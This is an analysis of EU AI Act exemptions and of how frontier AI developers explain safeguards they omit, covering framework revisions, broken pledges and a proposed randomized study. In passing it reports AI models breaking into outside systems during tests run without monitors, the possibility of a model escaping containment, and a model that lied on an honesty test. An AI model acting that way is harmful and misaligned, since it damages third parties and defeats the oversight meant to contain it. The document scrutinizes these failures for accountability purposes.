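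Such a document should also cover common safeguards that a developer has left out, as the amendment suggested for California would. Neither the Code's rules on safety mitigations nor Martino Lena's focus on value judgments guarantees that anyone will ask about these omissions. The AI Office could try this now, under its existing powers, by sending every developer of the most capable models the same short set of questions and comparing the replies.

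## Exemptions in the EU AI Act

Developers that follow the Code of Practice have to justify some of the safeguards they leave out. The AI Act itself exempts certain AI systems and models from whole sets of duties, so a company that qualifies does not have to explain why it lacks a particular safeguard. The company must give reasons for some of these exemptions, while others apply automatically.

| Exemption | What it removes | Who must give reasons | Who can reject them |
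|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6(3): harmless systems in high-risk areas | The duties for high-risk systems | The provider, in a document it keeps | A national authority or the AI Office, afterwards |
| Article 52(2): models above the computing threshold | The duties for models with systemic risk | The provider, when it notifies the Commission | The Commission |
| Article 46: urgent public needs | The wait for a conformity assessment | Whoever wants the system in use early | A national authority, normally beforehand |
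| Article 2(3): military and national security | The whole Act | Nobody | – |
| Article 2(6) and 2(8): research | The whole Act | Nobody | – |
| Article 53(2): open-source models | Two documentation duties | Nobody | – |

### A hiring tool under Article 6

Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI in eight areas, including hiring, credit and policing, that count as high-risk by default. The provider of such a system, usually the company that develops and sells it, must manage its risks, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and meet standards of accuracy and security. These duties were not written with frontier models in mind, but Article 6 is one of the clearest rules in AI law requiring a provider to justify leaving out safeguards that otherwise apply.

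Suppose a small company sells a program that reads job applications and copies each applicant's education and work history into a standard table. Recruitment is on the list, so the program is high-risk unless the company can use the exemption. According to *Article 6* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the program must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
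- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It looks for patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a person's assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The program seems to meet the first condition. The law firm Freshfields reports that the Commission's draft guidelines cite converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

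Article 6 exempts only systems that pose no significant risk of harm, but it treats meeting any one of four conditions as enough to show this. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) likewise require the provider to demonstrate that its system meets one of them. The provider therefore has to show what its system does, but apparently not how much harm it could do. For example, a system that copies data from job applicants' diplomas into a table would still be performing a narrow procedural task even if it often failed to read foreign diplomas and many applicants could lose a fair chance at a job as a result.

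The draft guidelines rule out some easy ways of claiming the exemption. The company cannot qualify just by requiring a person to check the results. If it also sells a program that ranks applicants using the table, the two programs count as a single system, and the first loses its exemption if together they influence decisions about applicants. A company also cannot rely on terms of service that forbid high-risk uses if its marketing promotes them, according to *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary by the law firm William Fry. That matters to frontier developers, whose general-purpose assistants can screen applications even if nobody designed them to.

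If the company's program profiles people, it is always high-risk, whatever explanation the company gives. Profiling means automatically evaluating a person from their data, for example by predicting how well they would do a job. Adding a suitability score to the table would therefore make the program high-risk. EU legislators thus removed the option to explain in the cases they considered most dangerous, much as Arcot and colleagues proposed for some governance provisions.

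If the program only copies data, the company must document its assessment that the exemption applies before selling the program, and give the document to a national authority on request. Article 6 does not specify what the assessment must contain. A useful one would list everything the program produces, explain why none of it sorts or scores applicants, and name the changes that would end the exemption. The company must also register the program in a public EU database.

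*Article 80* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires an authority that has "sufficient reason" to doubt a company's classification of an AI system as not high-risk to evaluate the system. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the company to comply with the full rules for high-risk systems by a deadline. The company faces a fine if it misses the deadline, or if the authority establishes that the company misclassified the system to avoid those rules.

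A company that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time seems to escape a fine. To use invented numbers, suppose that full compliance would cost €200,000 and that there is a 10% chance an authority will ever order it. Claiming the exemption then has an expected cost of €20,000, plus some disruption, so a company that is unsure whether it qualifies has a strong incentive to claim it. On paper, the company bears the burden of justification, but nobody tests its reasons unless an authority becomes suspicious.

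Frontier developers will mostly answer to the AI Office. The amendments to the Act, reproduced online in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), give the Office sole supervision of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If OpenAI sold a hiring program built on its own model, the Office could order the company to explain how the program worked and could inspect the company's European premises.

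### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On November 19, 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to simplify the AI Act. Under the proposal, a provider that used the Article 6 exemption would still have had to write an assessment but not register the system. According to a recital quoted in *Modificacion del RIA* (Fernández Hernández, 2025), registering these systems would be "a disproportionate compliance burden" because they pose no significant risk.

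That argument assumes that providers classify their systems correctly, and registration helps others check whether they do. Without an entry in the database, a rejected applicant or a journalist would have had no way of knowing that the company had exempted itself. An authority could still have demanded the assessment, but only if it knew about the product. Providers would have kept their assessments in their own files, much as American clinics keep their reasons for not encrypting patient data.

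The European Commission also pointed to its consultations, which had revealed late appointments of national authorities and a lack of technical standards. These were good reasons to postpone the duties for high-risk systems, since companies could not tell exactly what compliance required, but they were much less relevant to filling in a short form.

Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, restored the registration duty, as the law firm A&O Shearman reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The final law's preamble, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". Parliament adopted the law on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). It took effect on July 27.

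But the legislators also shortened the form. The original version, reproduced in Statewatch's *Annex II*, required "a short summary of the grounds" for treating the system as not high-risk, and a list of the countries where it was available. The current *Annex VIII* in the Commission's edition requires neither, though the provider still has to describe the system's purpose and name the condition it relies on.

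The public will therefore learn that a company has exempted itself, and under which condition, but not why it thinks the condition applies. The entry will still be of some use, because an outsider might accept that a program that "copies data from job applications" performs a narrow procedural task, but would question that claim about one that "helps recruiters prioritize applicants".

Removing the summary was probably a mistake. The provider has already written the full assessment, so summarizing it would take little extra time. Many summaries would no doubt have been boilerplate, as British companies' explanations often are, but authorities could have used even these to decide where to look first. Removing the list of countries also makes it harder for a national authority to tell which exempt systems are on sale in its territory.

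The public will learn even less about systems for policing, migration and border control. Under *Article 49*, these systems go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and the entry omits the exemption condition the provider claims. An authority can still ask for the assessment, but it has less information for choosing which assessments to request.

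The Omnibus moved the start of the main duties for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the main duties start on August 2, 2028. The Omnibus did not postpone the registration duty or Article 80, but both depend on the classification rules in Article 6, which it did postpone, so providers will probably have little to register until December 2027.

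The later dates create another exemption, which providers can use without giving reasons. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. Selling one unit before the duties start extends the exemption to all later units of the same model. The company with the hiring program could add its suitability score, start selling in November 2027, and not have to provide the safeguards or explain their absence until it significantly changes the design.

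Some critics think the Omnibus did too little for companies. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave companies more time. That is a fair description of the changes to the dates. The shorter form also does little for companies, though it leaves the public somewhat worse off.

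There are no meaningful figures yet on how many providers use the Article 6 exemption, because the rule does not apply until December 2027. The Act required the Commission to issue guidelines on high-risk classification by February 2026, but it published only a draft, in May. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft may discourage some providers from claiming the exemption, which Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) says could be narrower than many expect.

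### Arguing that a powerful model is harmless

Developers of general-purpose models must meet a stricter test. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's computing threshold, or of learning that it will. Under Article 52, the notification may include "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission is not persuaded, it must reject the arguments, and the developer must meet all the duties that apply to models with systemic risk.

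In *Schaffer*'s terms, the developer bears the burdens of both production and persuasion, and it has to persuade a regulator. Under Article 52, the developer must also argue about risk, whereas the provider of the hiring program only has to describe a task. The company in the opening example would almost certainly fail, because its own tests suggest that its model can help attackers exploit software flaws. A developer whose inefficient use of computing power left its model far behind the leading ones would have a better chance.

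Article 52 does not define "sufficiently substantiated", so a developer cannot know in advance how much evidence it needs. The Commission can also, on its own initiative, designate a model as posing systemic risk. Once six months have passed, the developer may ask the Commission to reconsider, but only with "objective, detailed and new reasons".

It does not seem to be publicly known whether any developer has argued under Article 52 that its model should not be classified as having systemic risk, or whether the Commission has rejected such an argument. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 does not require it to publish developers' arguments or its replies. If a powerful model is missing from the list, its developer may have persuaded the Commission or may never have notified it. If the Commission published a summary of each argument it accepted,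 the public could tell which had happened, and other developers could see what counts as good evidence.

These arguments will probably become more common. Developers keep using more computing power, so a fixed threshold will cover more and more models that are well behind the leaders. If dozens of developers can make the same case, the Commission would do better to raise the threshold than to treat each model as an exception.

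### Permission to start early

Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must normally complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 46, as given in VdA's *AI Act User Friendly Version*, a national authority can allow a particular system into use before the assessment is finished, for exceptional reasons such as public security, the protection of life and health, or the protection of key infrastructure. For example, a health service might ask to use a new system for sorting emergency calls during an epidemic.

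The authority can agree only for a limited time, and only if it concludes that the system meets the requirements. The provider must therefore still have the safeguards in place, but it can skip the wait. Other member states and the Commission then have 15 days to object. In the most urgent cases, police and civil protection agencies may start using a system and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results.

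This is a stronger check than the one on American federal agencies, whose own chief AI officers can waive a precaution. It is a useful template for a developer that needs to deploy a model before a safeguard is ready. The developer would have to persuade someone outside the company that waiting was more dangerous than deploying, and the permission would expire. For most Annex III systems, though, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself, so an exemption may save little time.

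### Exemptions without reasons

Under Article 2, the Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by a government or a private company. Nobody has to explain why the exclusion applies. The usual justification for the exclusion is that national security remains the responsibility of the member states. But a post on Verfassungsblog, a forum on constitutional law, argues that the exclusion conflicts with earlier EU case law and that national security is hard to distinguish from public security, which the Act does cover.

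The AI Act's military exclusion probably does not exempt a frontier model that its developer sells to both an army and the public. Its wording covers AI systems used exclusively for military purposes and, unlike the research exclusions, does not mention models. The developer would therefore still have to meet the Act's duties for the model itself, though perhaps not for the army's version of the product.

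Open-source developers get a much smaller exemption. Article 53(2), in the edition by the law firm Hannes Snellman, excuses them from writing technical documentation for the AI Office and from preparing information for companies that build on the model. In return, they must publish the model's weights, architecture and information on its use under a free license. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so the developer of a powerful open model must meet the full duties or persuade the Commission under Article 52 that the model does not pose such risk.

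It makes sense not to require open-source developers to give reasons for claiming the exemption, because anyone can download the model and confirm that it qualifies. Publishing a model also reveals some of the information that the missing documents would have contained. However, publication does not make a dangerous model safer and cannot be undone, which is a good reason to exclude models with systemic risk from the exemption. Outsiders cannot check claims to the military or research exemptions in the same way, yet the Act does not require reasons for those either.

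### Safeguards left out before release

The research exclusions matter most for frontier AI because developers often remove safeguards while testing a model. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act any research, testing and development done before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Article 2(6) excludes systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The Act does not require a developer relying on either exclusion to disclose which safeguards it left out.

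Giving researchers some freedom is reasonable because they run huge numbers of experiments, and writing a rationale for each would waste time. Some tests also require reduced safeguards, as OpenAI's hacking evaluation did. But that evaluation led to the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, which shows that a model can cause harm before release.

The scope of the exclusions is disputed. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the Article 2(8) exclusion ends when a company starts using a model internally, even if the public never gets access, because "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use in the EU. On this reading, a developer that gave its staff in Dublin an assistant built on an unreleased model could no longer rely on the exclusion. Internal use can begin long before release. Pistillo notes that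 OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it.

The Act's preamble contains an exception for models that a company uses only in internal processes, if those processes are not essential to its products and do not affect people's rights. However, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) confirms that models with systemic risk cannot qualify for it. This supports Pistillo's reading for these models, though he still calls the question open. A company that kept a model and all its outputs outside the EU might avoid the Act altogether.

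Article 2(6) could become a larger loophole if "scientific research" included a company's work on its next model. Pistillo argues that the term should not cover such work, because the preamble distinguishes scientific from product-oriented research. Training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would qualify, while using a model to make training more efficient would not. The distinction is hard to apply in practice because a developer may publish a new training method as science and use it in a product a year later. EU data protection law also defines scientific research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development.

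Even if the exclusions cover testing, developers may still have duties that apply to it. Pistillo points out that Article 55 and the Code expect the developer of a covered model to manage its risks throughout the model's life, including before release, and the Commission takes a similar view. If the model later goes on sale, the AI Office could therefore ask why the developer tested it without a monitor.

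The Act less clearly covers a model that its developer never releases or puts to work. OpenAI attributed most of the July activity to a research model that it had never planned to release. The exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the models did reach real systems, but OpenAI could argue that it had meant to run a contained test. If that argument succeeded, a developer would have to give fewer reasons for this kind of model than for any other, even though such a model did most of the damage.

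Pistillo uses EU chemicals law to interpret the word "scientific", but the law also suggests a better limit, which is to make an exemption for research depend on containment. It relaxes some rules for scientific research with less than one tonne of a substance a year, provided that researchers work "under controlled conditions" that minimize the exposure of people and the environment. An equivalent rule for AI could let developers test powerful models without the usual safeguards if they showed that the models were contained. To keep the paperwork manageable, the rule could apply only to models above a capability threshold and let developers submit one containment plan for a whole series of tests. The AI Office would need to see the plan before testing began, because a developer may not discover that its containment is inadequate until a model has escaped.

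## How companies' stated reasons compare with what they did

The EU AI Act exempts most research and testing, so the safeguards developers use before release depend largely on their own promises. Several groups have compared these promises across companies, and a few have checked whether the companies kept them. They found that companies had weakened many promises and broken some. Nobody has yet shown whether having to publish reasons changes how developers behave.

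### What the frameworks promise

The most detailed comparison comes from the research group SaferAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. Phrases such as "we may consider" scored lower than firm commitments.

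Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

| Area | Best company | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | Anthropic, 49% | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | Anthropic, 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | OpenAI, 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | OpenAI, 28% | 17% | 39% |

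The last column shows that a company that copied the best framework on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. Most companies therefore leave out commitments that at least one other company has made, and a reader could reasonably ask them why. But some of those commitments may be easy to make. The best score on 16 of the 65 criteria came from outside the five leading developers, and the researchers suggest that companies outside that group may face less pressure to keep their commitments.

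One criterion is whether a company explains why its framework excludes a category of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on it. Cohere said it excluded nuclear risks and self-replicating AI because research on how likely they are is still immature. That reason is better than a stock phrase because an expert could dispute it, but Cohere still promised less than any other company.

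These scores measure only documents, so a company that ignored its detailed framework would still score well, and one with a short framework would score badly even if its internal practices were good. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### Changes that companies did not mention

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and both weakened some commitments without a clear justification. In August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and changed "would" to "may" in several places. Google DeepMind removed the names of the councils that oversee its framework and began to allow comparisons with competitors' risks when justifying a release. The researchers contrasted these revisions with version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which came with a long public explanation.

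*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared the changes between successive versions of seven companies' frameworks with the companies' own accounts of those changes. Anthropic made 86 material changes in version 3.0 of its framework, and a reader could fully identify only 28 of them from the company's account. Anthropic explained at length why it had loosened its unilateral commitments, but it did not mention, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies showing every edit for most revisions, but it did not publish one for this revision.

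Across companies, Zhu counted 392 material changes in the eight revisions that came with some account. The companies clearly identified 140, mentioned 134 only vaguely or as part of a general class, and left out 118. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of these changes, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide the changes, since the people who write the announcements may be more interested in what is new.

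Since January 2026, California has required large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Companies did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five afterward. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law failed, and mostly different companies made the revisions in each group. But a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed. Zhu therefore proposes that developers list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens a commitment.

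Google DeepMind identified its changes more clearly in its next revision. It failed to do so for 13 of 27 changes in version 3.1, compared with 24 of 32 in version 3.0. Most of version 3.1's changes to existing commitments also made them stronger. Critics may have influenced the company, or it may just have had less to loosen.

Zhu's figures depend on judgments about which changes were material and whether companies described them clearly. Claude models did most of the initial coding and all the independent checks, and Zhu was the only person who coded the changes. The models' codes often differed from the final ones on whether a change was fully or only partly announced, so the finding that companies did not mention 30% of changes at all is more reliable than the finding that they did not clearly identify 64%.

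### Whether companies kept their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting model weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no criteria and looked for public evidence of each up to the end of 2024. The average company met 53% of the criteria, while OpenAI met 83% and Apple 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

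A zero meant the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would score the same as one with none. They also could not tell what the companies would have done without the commitments. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, in which case the difference is weak evidence about the effect of making commitments.

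The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the newest broad assessment. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, before the summer's break-ins. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that the top four companies had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached specified dangers.

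Meta improved its documents more than its conduct. It rose from sixth place to fourth and won praise for describing in more detail how it identifies risks. But the reviewers thought Meta had undermined its reasonable whistleblowing policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company.

The institute campaigns for stronger action against catastrophic AI risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members share its concerns. It also reports Mistral's complaint that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safeguards. The institute's descriptions of what companies changed are easier to check than its grades, and Stelling et al. and Zhu independently found similar weakening.

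The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that the effectiveness of safety frameworks is uncertain. Outsiders have done little to check whether developers follow them, partly because there is little public information and no standard audit.

### Google's Deep Think and xAI's honesty limit

The Midas Project, which campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies and tracks their policies, has followed some of their promises through to a model's release. In its review, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher argues that companies tend not to keep promises that conflict with releasing a model. She describes cases at Google and xAI, as well as the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

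On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for hard reasoning problems. It scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations when an update materially increases performance, so a reader would have expected Google to publish some.

When the Midas Project asked about Deep Think, a Google spokesperson said that it ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had run further tests and that they showed the launch was safe. The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published its model card, a report similar to a system card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

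If she is right, Google's first reason was wrong. The second may still be true, in which case Google had tested the model but not published the results on time. Either way, Google gave its reasons only after the release and because somebody asked. It published a card for the next model, but may have planned to before anyone complained.

xAI's promise was more precise. Its August 2025 framework ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control may be a greater danger with models that act on their own, as coding agents do.

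xAI's reason would have been more convincing if the company had written an exception for coding models into the framework a week earlier. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit. The limit may have led xAI to make its models more honest, or to train them until they barely passed. Scores on an honesty test that xAI had not seen would help to distinguish these possibilities.

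xAI had also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, despite a commitment to share its test results. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's hacking ability exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the next month, no longer contained them. A reader of the final framework alone would not have known that there was anything to explain.

### Anthropic and the UK's testers

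The UK government's AI Security Institute usually tests leading models before release. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, without submitting it to the institute. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that American organizations did vet the model, which had looser safeguards than usual and was open only to approved partners.

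In its launch announcement, Anthropic explained the limited access but not the missing British test. It wrote that only a set of US organizations could use the model, and that it was working with the US government to extend access in the US and abroad. When the press reported the missing test a week later, the British government replied only that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and other companies.

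On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two models, again reportedly without giving the institute access. The White House had asked both companies not to share the models until US authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026). An American official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models (Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026)).

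It is unclear whether the US government had made the same request about Mythos 5.1. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the government was already deciding in July which companies could use new models. But the British institute tested OpenAI's Astra in early September, so the government was not keeping every American model from the institute. Anthropic may have had no real choice, or it may have been more cautious than necessary after the US restricted exports of an earlier Mythos model in June.

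In October the administration reportedly withdrew its request, which left American developers free to share models with the institute before release (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). If Anthropic now resumes early testing in Britain, Washington's change of policy will be a better explanation than anything Anthropic wrote about Mythos 5.1. A useful rationale for the omission would have named whoever made the decision, so that critics could direct their objections to them.

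### Safeguards missing inside the companies

Omitted safety measures are hardest to see before a model is released. At a briefing in September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI said that models inside AI companies often have not gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents. He also warned that the tests companies publish may not represent how they use the models internally.

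Chan made these remarks to reporters and did not count how often safeguards were missing or link their absence to a particular incident. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both confirmed examples, including the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic said its Claude models were running without the monitoring and classifiers it uses on public versions when they broke into three companies' systems.

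Both companies disclosed these omissions after the harm. A hacking test may need a model that does not refuse to hack, but that need does not explain why nobody monitored the model closely enough to stop it.

### Why the record does not settle the question

Openness and good practice seem to go together. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at least a B- for sharing information and a C+ for assessing risk. It gave the five companies below Meta a D or D- for sharing information and a D- or F for assessing risk.

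But the graders relied largely on what companies had disclosed, so a company that tested its models thoroughly but published nothing would do badly on both measures. The leading companies may also be more open because they have larger safety teams, more money or more attention from the press. The research on British and Danish governance codes has the same problem.

Lists of broken promises are biased in the opposite direction, because outsiders can find more faults in a company that discloses more. Suppose two developers each make 50 promises and break 10. Outsiders can check 40 of the first company's promises but only 10 of the second's, because the second publishes less. If the broken promises are spread evenly, outsiders will find eight at the first company and two at the second, although both broke a fifth of their promises. Critics should therefore divide the number of broken promises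 they find by the number of promises they could check, which none of the assessments above does.

Google and xAI defended their decisions after releasing the models, so giving reasons could not have changed those releases. Any effect would have to appear in the next model, but by then much else has usually changed, which makes the effect hard to isolate. For example, the White House's request, the summer's break-ins and new powers for European regulators all came within about three months of one another.

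There is also no control group of similar developers who did not have to give reasons, whereas the antibiotic trial did have a control group. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. He may be right, but his evidence is that more companies now answer the survey, not that they have added safeguards.

### A study that could settle it

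Researchers could compare companies' reasons with their later actions by tracking individual omissions from one release to the next. They would first publish a list of perhaps ten common safeguards, such as monitoring of internal use and testing by outsiders, and define what counts as having each one. For every major release, they would record which safeguards were missing, whether the developer had given a specific reason, a general one or none, and whether any reason came before or after the decision. At the developer's next comparable release, people who did not know which omissions it had explained would check whether the missing safeguards were now in place.

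This would greatly improve on the present record, but it would not isolate the effect of giving reasons. Companies may prefer to explain omissions they already plan to fix, as OpenAI did when it described its unfinished monitoring in February. Explained omissions would then be fixed sooner even if the explanations had no effect.

A regulator could solve this problem with a randomized study. Before each release, developers would tell the regulator which of the ten safeguards were missing, and the regulator would demand written reasons for a random half of the omissions. Both halves would face the same laws, incidents and political pressure, so a lasting difference between them would probably come from having to give reasons. Developers would keep all their existing duties, so the study would not require anyone to give up a safeguard.

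Counting individual safeguards instead of whole models would produce many more cases. If eight developers each made five major releases a year and left out three of the ten safeguards each time, there would be 120 omissions a year. Suppose companies normally fix 20% of omissions by the next release, and having to give reasons raises this to 40%. A study would need about 80 omissions in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference, and collecting them would take 16 months. Many of the omissions would be the same gap recurring at the same company, so three years is a more realistic estimate.

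A developer that had to explain one missing safeguard might also reconsider the others. That would shrink the difference between the groups and make the duty to explain look less effective than it was. The regulator could reduce this problem by assigning whole releases, rather than single omissions, to each group, but the study would then take much longer.

The researchers would also have to verify the safeguards directly, because if they relied on system cards, they might find only that companies had learned to describe their safeguards better. An inspector with access to a developer's systems could check whether a monitor was running, how much traffic it covered, and whether anyone acted on its alerts.
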